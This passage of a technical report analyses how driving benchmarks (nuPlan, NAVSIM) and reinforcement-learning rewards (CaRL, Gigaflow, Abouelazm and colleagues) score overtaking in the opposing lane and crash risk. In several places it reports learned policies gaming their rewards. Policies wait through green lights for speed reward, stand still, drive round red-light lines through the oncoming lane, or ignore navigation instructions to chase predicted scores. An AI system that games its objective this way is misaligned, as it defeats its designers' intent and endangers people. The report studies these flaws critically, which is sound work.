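Elluswamy's example also combines two judgements that can come from different sources. Deciding whether the puddle is worth avoiding is partly a matter of taste, which a policy can sensibly learn from human driving. Whether the opposing lane will stay clear for long enough depends mostly on distance and speed, so a designer can calculate how much clear road the manoeuvre needs, require the car to see that far, and still leave the puddle to the learned policy. The example is therefore a good argument against writing rules for everything, but it gives little reason to reject a rule for the gap in oncoming traffic.

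### What nuPlan counts as good driving

Because path error says so little about safety, benchmark designers began to simulate the planned drive and score the outcome. In nuPlan's closed-loop test, the planner controls the car for 15 seconds in a recorded traffic scene. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, give the score as

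$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times DDC \times MP \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 4\,SC + 2\,C}{16}$$

Any of the four multipliers can reduce the score to zero:

- $NC$ is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and ½ if it hits an object such as a traffic cone.
- $DAC$ is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area.
- $DDC$ is ½ if it drives more than 2 m against oncoming traffic, and 0 beyond 6 m.
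- $MP$ is 0 if it makes less than 20 per cent of the human driver's progress.

In the weighted average, $TTC$ is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.95 seconds from a predicted collision and 0 otherwise. $EP$ is the car's progress as a share of the human driver's, $SC$ measures compliance with the speed limit, and $C$ measures comfort.

Under this formula, a planner that holds back too much scores zero, just as it would if it crashed. This happens, for example, if it covers 11 m where the human covered 60 m. A planner that keeps up with the human but has a near miss, meaning that it breaks the time-to-collision limit, scores 11/16. The human drivers often exceeded the speed limit, so a planner that obeys it cannot always match their progress.

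The formula works especially badly when a lane is blocked. Suppose the human driver used the opposing lane to pass a parked van at normal town speed. A planner that copies the human gets 0 for driving against traffic, but one that waits behind the van for the whole 15 seconds also gets 0, for lack of progress. Such scenes are probably rare in the test set that Dauner and colleagues used, because replaying the human drives there gives an average direction score of 99 out of 100.

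### The first NAVSIM score

NAVSIM uses a simpler formula for policies that drive from camera images. The policy plans four seconds of driving from a single recorded moment, and the simulator then moves the car along that plan while the other traffic repeats its recorded motion. The Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) for each scene is

$$PDMS = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

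Dauner and colleagues left the driving-direction term out of the first competition along with other extra terms, citing technical issues or little effect. Version 1.1 records driving against traffic but gives it no weight in the score. Since the opposing lane is part of the drivable area, a car can spend all four seconds there without lowering its score.

The formula values progress and time to collision equally. A plan with full progress and a near miss scores $(5 + 0 + 2)/12 = 7/12$, and a plan with no progress and no near miss scores $(0 + 5 + 2)/12$, which is the same. Even when a near miss is certain, going is no worse than waiting. An actual collision scores 0, so a policy that maximised this score would accept up to a 5/12, or 42 per cent, chance of a crash to make full progress instead of none. (As *S2Planner* (2026) warns, the formula applies to each scene and not to scores averaged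 over a data set.)

*NAVSIM* defends the weights as reasonable and reports that the top three entries in its 2024 competition would keep their places if all three terms counted equally. But progress and time to collision would still have the same weight as each other, so this check does not test the trade-off between them.

The score measures a policy's progress against that of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that is given the exact positions of other road users. By default, PDM-Closed tries five speeds on each of three paths: the lane centre, 1 m to its left and 1 m to its right. It therefore stays behind a truck or van that fills the lane, and a policy that also stays behind instead of overtaking loses little or nothing. If PDM-Closed would cover less than 5 m, low progress does not lower the score.

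The tie at 7/12 therefore matters most where PDM-Closed can get past an obstacle, such as a van that leaves much of the lane free. A car 2 m wide, driving 1 m left of the centre of a 3.5 m lane, extends 25 cm over the line.

Human drivers fall short of this progress standard, making 87.5 per cent of PDM-Closed's progress in the test scenes. This shortfall accounts for the entire difference between their score of 94.8 and a perfect 100. A policy that made full progress could have a near miss in one scene out of eight and still match their score.

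The score also affects the training data. To remove labelling errors, the NAVSIM team discarded scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8. A human near miss scores at most 7/12, so the filter removes them all. It also removes drives in which the human made less than 52 per cent of PDM-Closed's progress, unless the 5 m exception applies. Imitation policies trained on the remaining scenes therefore learn from fewer examples of drivers holding back.

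Four seconds is also too short to show the outcome of many passes. Suppose the car pulls out from rest to go round the van in the first section's example, with an oncoming vehicle 90 m away at 50 km/h. After four seconds the two are 22 m apart and 1.1 seconds from colliding. This is above NAVSIM's limit of 0.9 seconds, so the plan gets full marks for safety. If neither vehicle braked, they would meet about 5.1 seconds after the car set off, before it had finished the 5.8-second bypass.

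The collision term also leaves out crashes that happen while the car is stationary, because the recorded traffic cannot brake for it. This is sensible when the car is waiting in its own lane, but it means the term doesn't penalize a car that is hit after stopping beside the van with its front in the opposing lane.

### Driving against traffic in the second version

Version 2 of NAVSIM, which Cao and colleagues introduced, does penalise use of the opposing lane. Its extended score (EPDMS) is

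$$EPDMS = NC \times DAC \times DDC \times TLC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

$TLC$ is traffic light compliance. $LK$ is lane keeping, which the car fails if it stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds. $HC$ is comfort, and $EC$, extended comfort, penalises abrupt changes between successive plans.

Cao and colleagues define the direction term in their supplementary material by how far the car travels against traffic within any one second. The score is halved if that distance reaches 2 m and is zero if it reaches 6 m. The rule counts the car only when its centre is in the opposing lane, so an intrusion of less than half the car's width carries no penalty. Distance travelled in intersections does not count either.

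Because the rule measures distance over one second, it acts as a speed limit in the opposing lane. The table shows the rule's effect on a 25 m stretch, assuming the car's centre is across the line for at least a second.

| Speed in the opposing lane | Distance in one second | Direction score | Time to cover 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 km/h | 1.9 m | 1 | 12.9 s |
| 15 km/h | 4.2 m | ½ | 6.0 s |
| 30 km/h | 8.3 m | 0 | 3.0 s |

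A car that crawls past the obstacle keeps full marks for direction, although it spends four times as long facing oncoming traffic as the car that scores zero. This is the opposite of what makes a pass safe, which is to get out of the lane quickly. (The lane-keeping term would penalise the crawling car, but it is worth at most 2/16 of the score.)

The designers waive the rule's penalty if the human driver in the recording committed the same violation. Cao and colleagues give the example of briefly entering the opposite lane to get around a static obstacle. Without the waiver, a sensible bypass at 30 km/h on an empty road would score the same as a head-on crash.

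But the waiver depends on what the human did, not on how the policy carried out the same manoeuvre. If the human went round the van while the road was clear, a policy that pulls out later or stays out longer also incurs no direction penalty, though a collision would still count. Under the formula, as *SafeDrive* (2026) also states it, the waiver applies only if the human scored exactly zero. A policy that copies a human bypass at 15 km/h therefore has its score halved, while one that copies a bypass at 30 km/h receives no penalty. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the waiver could hide important failures, since human driving is not always a gold standard for safety.

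Version 2 also tests recovery from mistakes, using the displaced starting positions described earlier, but its designers discarded the starts most relevant to passing, those that already broke the rule on driving against traffic. The benchmark therefore does not test whether a policy that starts well into the opposing lane finishes the pass or drops back.

The table compares the three scores when every other term is perfect. The last column shows the largest crash risk a policy could take to make full progress instead of none.

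| Score | Standard for progress | Opposing lane | Full progress, near miss | No progress, no near miss | Acceptable crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Human driver | Penalised | 11/16 | 0 | Anything below 100% |
| NAVSIM version 1 | PDM-Closed | Recorded, no effect | 7/12 | 7/12 | 42% |
| NAVSIM version 2 | PDM-Closed | Penalised, with a waiver | 11/16 | 11/16 | 31% |

### Training a policy on the score

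Researchers increasingly use these scores to train policies as well as to test them. The winner of the 2024 NAVSIM competition, Hydra-MDP, extended TransFuser with a network that predicts each term of the score for many candidate paths. It chooses a path by combining those predictions with a measure of how closely the path resembles human driving. It scored 91.3 on the public test, compared with 83.9 for TransFuser. A successor, *Hydra-MDP++* (2025), added terms for traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort because the original terms missed some unsafe behaviour.

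Other systems use the score more directly. *FlowR2A* (2026) builds its training reward from PDMS. *DriveDPO* (2025) uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse outputs, to make driving safer. It evaluates the result with PDMS.

The separate score terms are more informative than the totals. *Driving on Registers* (2026) presents DrivoR, a camera-only system. The paper's supplementary material gives the formula for scoring candidate paths and notes that the averaged terms allow compromises, such as between comfort and progress. The table compares DrivoR with LTF (an imitation policy), PDM-Closed and the human drivers on the NAVSIM version 1 test.

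| Driver | Collision score | Time-to-collision score | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 97.4 | 92.4 | 79.0 | 83.8 |
| DrivoR, 65,000 extra training samples | 99.1 | 96.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| DrivoR, 134,000 extra training samples | 99.1 | 96.9 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
| PDM-Closed | 94.6 | 89.9 | 99.9 | 89.1 |
| Human | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

DrivoR beats LTF on both safety and progress, so a policy can score higher without taking more risk. The two systems also differ in design and training data. Doubling the extra data, however, raised the progress score by 1.3 points but did not improve the collision or time-to-collision score. The final version has nearly the same overall score as the human drivers, but it makes more progress and has near misses in about 3 per cent of scenes. The human safety scores are perfect partly because a filter removed scenes with poor human scores.

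On version 2's harder scenes, the best-scoring learned systems are more cautious than LTF. These figures come from the public leaderboard in March 2026, and the middle columns cover only the original recorded scenes.

| System | Collision score | Progress | Extended comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 96.2 | 84.1 | 79.1 | 25.1 |
| ZTRS | 98.8 | 66.6 | 44.0 | 48.1 |
| SimScale | 99.5 | 69.6 | 28.4 | 53.2 |
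| DrivoR | 99.1 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 54.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 94.4 | 100 | 36.0 | 56.6 |

This suggests that optimising a benchmark score does not always make a policy rush. The multipliers are a likely reason, because one violation reduces a scene's score to zero, while giving up a tenth of the progress lowers it by about 3 per cent. Keeping to the drivable area mattered most here, and LTF scored only 79.5 on that measure, against 98.2 for DrivoR.

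Still, PDM-Closed comes first overall, even though it loses about six times as many points to collisions as DrivoR. It is helped by a perfect progress score, which it gets because progress is measured against PDM-Closed itself. SimScale's extended comfort score is also a concern for passing, because SimScale's plan changed abruptly from one step to the next in most of the original scenes. A car that did this while going round a van might start to pull out and then hesitate.

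A policy can score well while failing at its task, and the clearest evidence comes from navigation. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested Hydra-MDP with alternative instructions at intersections, such as turning right where the recorded driver had gone another way. Hydra-MDP failed to follow more than 30 per cent of them. It chose paths with high predicted safety scores even when they led the wrong way, because the score barely penalised ignoring the instruction.

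None of these results shows a policy using the opposing lane to raise its score, but this could not be detected from a version 1 total, which driving against traffic does not affect. On version 2, DrivoR scored 99.3 for direction in the original scenes and 97.3 from displaced starts, well above LTF's 84.2. Training on score terms does not guarantee a high direction score from displaced starts, since NavFormer, a baseline that borrows Hydra-MDP's planning component, fell from 95.7 to 83.5. Even a high direction score can include intrusions into the opposing lane, because the waiver excuses those that the human driver also made.

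## Route-completion rewards in large-scale simulation

Choosing weights for many reward terms is hard, so some researchers reward little besides progress and rely on a huge amount of simulated practice to teach the rest. The main evidence for this approach comes from two systems, CaRL and Gigaflow. Both score well on benchmarks, but those benchmarks only lightly test passing when there is oncoming traffic.

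### How CaRL's reward treats the opposing lane

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a policy in the CARLA simulator that earns points only by covering its route. Every tenth of a second it receives

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route covered in that step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each $p_t$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the points while the car breaks a lesser rule, such as the speed limit. A major infraction ends the drive, and $T$ subtracts 1 point if the infraction was a collision or running a red light.

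The factor is 0 in the opposing lane, so the car earns nothing for distance covered there. Going 25 m around a parked van on a 1 km route forfeits 2.5 points. This loss is much smaller than the opposing-lane penalty in Knox and colleagues' survey, and it does not encourage crashing as a way to avoid it. A car that stops beside the van also earns nothing, so the reward encourages finishing the pass or dropping back.

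The main deterrent to crashing is the loss of future rewards for progress. Training discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 for each tenth of a second of delay, so all future driving on a 1 km route at 50 km/h is worth about 14 points. The collision penalty adds only 1 point to that loss.

Suppose the car has stopped behind the van and needs 5.8 seconds to get round it. A successful bypass returns 7.76 points, a crash halfway through returns −0.74, and waiting ten seconds for a completely safe gap returns 2.84. The acceptable crash probability is

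$$p^* = \frac{7.76 - 2.84}{7.76 + 0.74} \approx 0.58$$

One of the smaller penalties makes the policy much more careful than this. If the car comes within one second of a predicted collision, its points are halved for the next 50 seconds. A gap certain to cause such a near miss is therefore worth less than a safe gap up to seven seconds later, even if there is no chance of a crash.

Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep the collision penalty small so that the policy does not lose points for starting to drive early in training. As a result, a crash halfway along the route scores about 49, compared with 0 for staying parked, so the reward fails Knox and colleagues' check on the order of preference.

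The team also found that a progress reward in nuPlan made policies rush, driving aggressively and doing less to avoid collisions. Scenes there last 15 seconds, and a car that finishes its route early has no reward left to lose. To counter this, the team awarded 60 of the 100 points for reaching the end of the scene without a major infraction and the other 40 for progress.

### Do extra reward terms make a policy worse?

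The main evidence against elaborate rewards is a comparison with the reward used to train Roach, an older CARLA policy. Roach's reward adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and orientation, which hand-written rules calculate at each step. Jaeger and colleagues trained policies on this reward and on the route-completion reward, and varied the mini-batch size, the number of samples used for each update of the network. The table shows the Driving Score, the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.

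| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger mini-batch, the policy trained on Roach's reward got stuck on many routes, because a stationary car still earns reward for position and orientation. Roach's reward also taught some policies to wait at green lights. A car stopped at a red light is at exactly the desired speed and earns the full speed reward, so a policy can increase its reward by waiting through the green phase until the light turns red again.

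Large mini-batches let many simulators run in parallel. With 300 million samples, 30 times more than earlier work in CARLA, CaRL reached a Driving Score of 64, against 22 for Roach with its published settings. CaRL collided with vehicles at about a seventh of Roach's rate. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner, did better, with a score of 73 and half CaRL's collision rate, although PDM-Lite receives the type of each upcoming scenario from the simulator.

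This is good evidence that CaRL's reward scales, but weaker evidence that extra terms are harmful. With each reward trained at the mini-batch size that suits it, CaRL's scores 38 and Roach's 34, a difference smaller than the spread between Roach's training runs. The gap between CaRL's 64 and Roach's 22 also reflects more data and better settings, since new settings alone raised Roach's score to 34.

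On nuPlan, a second version of the policy scored 93.1 in reactive traffic, compared with 90.6 for the original, though it also had twice the training data. Its reward added terms for progress, time to collision, speed compliance and comfort, weighted in the same proportions as in the benchmark. The team does not recommend this reward in general, because in CARLA the policy learned to stand still. This problem does not arise in nuPlan, where the car starts at the human driver's speed and so cannot avoid driving.

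CaRL's reward is not especially simple either, since it has five lesser penalties and six ways to end a drive. Without the penalty for straying from the lane centre, the policy treated the whole road surface as one space and drove unnaturally. Whether a term can reward a car for standing still seems to matter more than the number of terms.

### One policy with many driving styles

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used Gigaflow, Apple's driving simulator, to train a policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. Training took under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. It used self-play, in which the same network controls every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world, and learns from all their experience. It used no recordings of human driving.

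The reward has positive terms for reaching a goal and for staying centred in and aligned with the lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration. Having this many terms did not prevent training on a very large scale, which is further reason to doubt that a large number of terms is harmful in itself.

The team randomised the reward weights instead of searching for the right ones. Each simulated driver gets its own set, which the network receives as an input alongside the surrounding traffic. Two drivers in the same position can then have different best actions, so the network learns a range of driving styles. Some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a rare few drive against the flow of traffic. No driver can see another's weights, so each has to cope with neighbours it cannot predict. After training, an engineer can choose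 a style by setting the weights, like the adjustable risk budgets in a later section.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and their paper, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, gives exact numbers for a similar reward. A driver earns 0.25 points at each waypoint, roughly every five seconds. A collision subtracts $C(1 + 0.1v)$ points, where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second and $C$ is a random weight between 0 and 1. In a crash at 10 m/s, the most careful drivers ($C = 1$) lose 2 points, as much as they earn in about 40 seconds of driving. A driver with a weight of 0.1 loses 0.2 points, less than the reward for one waypoint.

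A crash ends the drive only for drivers with a weight of 0.5 or more, while the others continue collecting points. For a driver with a weight of 0.1, even a certain crash is worthwhile if it brings one more waypoint.

The weights change behaviour mostly when they are low. Drivers with a collision weight below 0.1 make up a tenth of the traffic, but 49 per cent of crashes involved at least one of them. Raising the weight for leaving the road above 0.25 made no further difference. An engineer who raises a safety weight may therefore get a less than proportional increase in caution.

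### Three million kilometres between incidents

In a long simulated test, Gigaflow's cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, and that a San Francisco study found one crash per 24,800 km.

The comparison provides little evidence about driving among people, because for this test the team set every car's weights to prioritise safety and reduced the random disturbances in how the cars move. A car that pulled out too late would have met an oncoming driver with the same training and a strong incentive to avoid a crash.

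The benchmarks are a better test, because other software controls the surrounding traffic. Gigaflow scored 93.8 on nuPlan, slightly above the rule-based PDM-Closed, without training on nuPlan's data. In Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The team judged only five of those collisions to be both avoidable and its policy's fault. Jaeger and colleagues object that tests of this kind in Waymax take the route from the human driver's path, which can reveal the lane the human used. If the human used the opposing lane to pass a van, the route may reveal the decision that the test is supposed to examine.

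Sisask and colleagues report Gigaflow's CARLA results beside those of their own policy and count collisions separately from cars that got stuck. The last three columns are infraction rates, so lower is better.

| Test and policy | Driving Score | Vehicle collisions | Blocked | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0, Gigaflow | 93 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Leaderboard 1.0, Tartu policy | 29 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
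| Longest6, Gigaflow | 92 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Longest6, Tartu policy | 23 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

The Tartu policy hits other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow does, but it gets blocked far more often. It is about a tenth of Gigaflow's size and had never driven on CARLA's maps, so the table does not show that self-play causes the blocking.

### Simulated drivers that give way

The Tartu policy gets blocked in two situations, one of which is overtaking. The car pulls out while another vehicle is approaching in the opposing lane, both brake in time, and then neither moves. On a real road, the car would be stopped partly in the opposing lane, and avoiding a collision would depend on the oncoming driver noticing it and braking. Overtaking also accounted for 3 of the policy's 15 collisions with vehicles, all while the car was in the oncoming lane.

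In the Tartu simulator, a red light is represented by a line across the lane entering the junction, and the policy loses points for crossing it. The policy sometimes also used the oncoming lane to drive round the end of this line. This explained about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that the team inspected.

Self-play gives the policy some reason to count on others to brake. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of self-play's successes are in variants of zero-sum games, where one side's loss is the other's gain, and that driving is probably not zero-sum. An oncoming simulated driver usually loses points in a crash too, so unlike a chess opponent, which punishes mistakes, it learns to brake for a car that has pulled out too late. The car that pulled out learns that it can rely on this.

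The Tartu experiments fit this account. In 63 test encounters at junctions and roundabouts, two copies of the policy never collided, but the vehicle on the main road gave way to the one from the side road in 59 per cent of the encounters. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policy relies too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation.

More training does not necessarily fix this. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies for up to 100 billion steps with either a simple or a complex reward, then tested them against copies of themselves and against vehicles that follow a standard car-following formula. Scale alone did not close the performance gap between the two kinds of traffic. According to the paper, Gigaflow's randomised weights solve much of this problem by exposing the policy to drivers who do not cooperate.

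A simulated driver with a low collision weight differs from a person who holds their speed because they have right of way or have not seen the other car. Real drivers can also make a pass harder by speeding up during it, as some did in Llorca and García's recordings. Gigaflow's traffic scored 0.62 on a Waymo test of how closely simulated driving resembles recorded driving, but that overall score does not isolate how an oncoming driver reacts to a car in their lane. Drivers in self-play probably yield more readily than real ones, though these results do not measure by how much.

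Some researchers are bringing human driving back into training. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may fail to coordinate safely with people, and rewards the policy for resembling a model of human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues add a small amount of recorded human driving to self-play in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026).

### Overtaking on Bench2Drive

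Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark, scores overtaking separately. It has 44 kinds of scenario with five routes each (*VECTOR-Drive*, 2026). Each route contains one hazard, such as a construction obstacle, and the benchmark groups the scenarios into five skills (*BLUE*, 2026). An obstacle forces the car into the opposing lane only on roads with no second lane in its own direction. The overtaking score is a single percentage, so it does not show how a policy did on those roads alone.

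The table combines results from *Scene-Adaptive VLA* (2026) and *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). The published percentages are consistent with a total of 45 overtaking routes.

| Policy | Overtaking success | Routes out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 17.8% | 8 |
| VAD | 24.4% | 11 |
| DriveMoE | 40.0% | 18 |
| SimLingo | 57.0% | about 26 |
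| Orion | 71.1% | 32 |
| TFv6 with speed scoring | 77.8% | 35 |
| TFv6 | 97.8% | 44 |

Success means completing the route without an infraction, so hitting an oncoming vehicle and staying stuck behind the obstacle both count as failures. These sources do not report the two separately. The lower TFv6 result comes from a new training objective that scores possible speeds, which led to nine fewer successful routes. Success at emergency braking also fell, from 92 to 75 per cent, which suggests more collisions rather than more waiting, but the published rates are not enough to confirm this. The same paper shows that changing the controller's settings moves a single trained model from cautious driving to driving that favours traffic flow, so an overtaking rate describes a policy only at the setting tested.

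The best result is impressive but rests on few trials. A policy that fails one pass in ten would still complete at least 44 of 45 routes about 5 per cent of the time. The routes are also only about 150 m long, according to *Judge, Then Drive* (2026), which is long enough to pass a parked van but too short for the 275 m truck overtake in the first section.

These scores also provide little evidence about progress rewards. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that SimLingo learned from PDM-Lite's driving, and that many earlier systems learned from another simulated expert. It also notes that the policies train in a town that appears in the test.

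### Seeing far enough, and counting rare crashes

CaRL's view is too short for some of the passes in this report. Jaeger and colleagues extended it from Roach's 30 m to 78 m ahead because policies were failing to detect fast vehicles in time. The standing-start bypass in the first section uses 105 m of road. CARLA's traffic can reach 80 km/h, and at that speed even a rolling bypass needs about 92 m. The Tartu policy's view extends 100 m. With a 78 m view, a policy can learn to pull out when no car is visible, but it cannot determine whether the gap is long enough.

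CaRL's training is also too short to reveal very small risks. Its 300 million samples amount to about 8,300 hours, or 137,000 km at its average test speed of 16.4 km/h. The training routes have at most ten scenarios per kilometre, so training included at most about 1.4 million scenarios. Even if every one had been a pass in the opposing lane, a crash risk of one in ten million per pass would probably not have caused a single crash.

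Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk of a crash is below one in ten million per pass takes about 30 million passes without a crash. Gigaflow simulates 7.2 million km of driving an hour, so if its cars used the opposing lane to pass something every 10 km, they would complete that many passes in under two days. Its training also discards the samples the policy would learn least from, up to 80 per cent of them, which concentrates learning on unusual situations. But the measured risk would apply only to the simulated oncoming drivers. If they brake for a car that real drivers would hit, the estimate will be too low, however many kilometres are simulated.

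## Penalising danger before a crash happens

A penalty that applies only at impact gives a policy little to learn from, because most dangerous passes end without a crash. A car that returns to its lane with a fifth of a second to spare gets the same reward as one with ten seconds to spare. If a certain gap leads to a crash once in 1,000 passes, the policy needs about 100,000 passes to estimate the risk to within 10 per cent. If one pass in 20 is a near miss, it needs about 2,000 to estimate the near-miss rate as precisely.

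A crash penalty is slow to affect the decision that caused the crash. A deep Q-network learns the value of each step from its estimate for the next one. With one decision a second, a crash at the end of an 11-second overtake first lowers the estimate for the final second. The estimate for pulling out changes only after at least ten more updates in the right order. Penalties for near misses, small clearances and short times to collision shorten this delay because they apply while the danger is still building.

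### Near misses, clearance and time to collision

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, gave near misses the same penalty as crashes. Their policy drove a 16 m truck on a simulated one-way motorway. It lost 10 points for a collision, and also lost 10 if it came within 2.5 seconds of another vehicle or made another driver brake harder than 4.5 m/s². (A crash still cost more overall, because it also ended the drive.)

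On a two-way road, the same 2.5-second threshold could make overtaking more dangerous. At 90 km/h, a car travels 62.5 m in that time. If the car overtaking the truck in the first section's example pulled out 62.5 m behind it instead of 20 m, the pass would take 18.6 seconds rather than 11 and use 930 m of road rather than 550. The drivers Llorca and García filmed left only 12 or 13 m.

Time to collision, the time until two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed or direction, works better because it accounts for how fast the gap is closing. A 50 m gap to the truck ahead closes in nine seconds, while a 50 m gap to an oncoming vehicle closes in one. But a designer who measures only distance along the road will get a short time to collision for every oncoming vehicle, including those that stay in their own lane. A policy penalised for those short times would learn to slow down whenever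 it met oncoming traffic.

### A risk field around other road users

In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues measure danger both along the road and to the side. They arrange the whole reward in levels:

| Level | What it covers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | Reaching the goal, colliding or leaving the road | Up to 50 either way |
| 0 | Traffic rules | −1 per step for a violation |
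| 1 | Progress | Up to +1 per step |
| 1* | Risk from vehicles and obstacles | Down to −1 per step |
| 2 | Desired speed and position in the lane | Weight of 0.25 |
| 3 | Comfort | Weight of 0.06 |

The levels resemble a rulebook, a ranked set of driving rules (see the next section), but here the ranking only sets the weights in a sum. Rulebooks often rank progress last, but the team ranked it near the top because a policy that gets almost no reward for moving may learn to stand still. If progress had the comfort level's weight, a car at full speed would get only 0.06 points per step for it, while the risk penalty can be up to 1.

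The reward has no penalty for running out of time, so that the policy does not learn to avoid long waits that are sometimes necessary. The desired-speed term does subtract 0.125 points for each step the car stands still. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting for ever would lose 12.5 points, while any collision loses at least 25, so the car has no incentive to crash just to end a wait. But the 50 points for reaching the goal give it a strong incentive to take risks. Based on the final outcomes alone, a car behind a van that never moves would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of a full-speed crash to get past.

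The risk level is meant to discourage such gambles. For each nearby vehicle or obstacle, it computes a penalty of the form

$$P = \left[\left(\frac{g_x}{r_x}\right)^{a} + \left(\frac{g_y}{r_y}\right)^{b} + 1\right]^{-4}$$

Here $g_x$ is the gap along the road and $g_y$ is the gap to the side, with any overlap counting as zero. The car should keep clearances of $r_x$ and $r_y$ in those directions. The penalty is 1 at contact and decreases in every direction, so lines of equal penalty are roughly ellipses around the other vehicle.

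The team calculates this penalty in two ways and averages the results. The first uses fixed clearances of 2 m along the road and 0.5 m to the side. The second uses an extension of RSS to set the clearances from the vehicles' speeds and braking ability. Where paths cross at an intersection, the second calculation uses time to collision instead, with no penalty above seven seconds and the maximum at 0.7 seconds or less.

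For a vehicle travelling the same way, the exponent $a$ is 4 and $b$ is 2. For an oncoming vehicle or a stationary obstacle, the two values are swapped, which makes the penalty depend more sharply on the gap to the side. With fixed clearances and the vehicles side by side, the swap raises the penalty for a 25 cm gap from 0.41 to 0.78 and lowers the penalty for a 75 cm gap from 0.009 to 0.001. The car is therefore penalised for passing very close to an oncoming vehicle, but hardly at all for meeting one in the next lane.

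The policy in this study drove at no more than 6 m/s. If the same settings applied to the truck overtake, with the car and the oncoming vehicle both at 90 km/h, the clearance along the road would be 195 m. The table shows the resulting penalty while the car is in the opposing lane.

| Distance to oncoming vehicle | Time to impact | Risk penalty per step |
|---|---|---|
| 550 m | 11 s | Less than 0.001 |
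| 200 m | 4 s | 0.03 |
| 100 m | 2 s | 0.20 |
| 50 m | 1 s | 0.39 |

At full speed the car earns 1 point per step for progress, so it would still be gaining points one second before a head-on crash. The penalty also grows large only in the last few seconds, when the car is past the critical position and can no longer easily drop back. The penalties do add information, because training can carry them back to the decision to pull out and they arise in safe passes as well as in crashes, but they are much smaller than the size of the danger suggests.

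Another weakness is that when several road users are nearby, only the one with the highest penalty counts. A car that squeezes between a parked van and an oncoming car therefore receives no larger penalty than if it had passed the riskier of the two alone.

### Fewer collisions, more cars off the road

The team tested the reward at simulated intersections without traffic lights, not in overtaking. The policy used a camera and a laser scanner to choose a target speed and a position in the lane. It trained at seven intersections in CARLA and then drove through three others in light, medium and heavy traffic. The team compared the full reward with cut-down versions of it, not with rewards from other research groups. One version covered only traffic rules and progress. Another, which the table compares with the full reward, added driving style and comfort.

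| Traffic density | Collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

The paper reports that the risk penalty cut collisions by 21 per cent on average. That figure matches the average fall in percentage points in this table, which is a relative fall of about 42 per cent. However, an increase in cars leaving the road offset nearly half of the improvement.

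Leaving the road incurs a 50-point penalty, at least as large as that for any collision, so the final penalties do not explain why it became more common. A likelier reason is that moving sideways is a quick way to reduce the risk penalty. On a road with a verge, that may be the right response to an oncoming vehicle, but it is a poor one if the vehicle would have missed the car anyway.

The policy became safer without standing still. It never ran out of time in the tests, and its average speed rose slightly in light traffic and fell slightly in heavy traffic. But it still crashed in a fifth to two-fifths of its drives, so it is far from usable, and the tests do not show how it would choose a gap in the opposing lane.

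### How severe the crash would be

The collision penalty in *Balancing Progress and Safety* depends on the car's speed at impact:

$$-50\left(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{v}{v_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the car's own speed and $v_{\max}$ is 6 m/s, or 21.6 km/h. The penalty is meant to make the car slow down before a possible collision. But like the speed-squared penalty in the second section, it ignores the other vehicle's speed, so a car stopped in the opposing lane when an oncoming vehicle hits it receives the smallest possible penalty.

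The table compares this penalty with the square of the closing speed, which is a rough guide to the energy two similar vehicles have to absorb.

| Crash | Penalty in the paper | Closing speed | Relative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 20 km/h hits the parked van | 48 | 20 km/h | 1 |
| Car standing in the opposing lane, oncoming car at 50 km/h | 25 | 50 km/h | 6 |
| Car at 20 km/h meets the same car head-on | 48 | 70 km/h | 12 |

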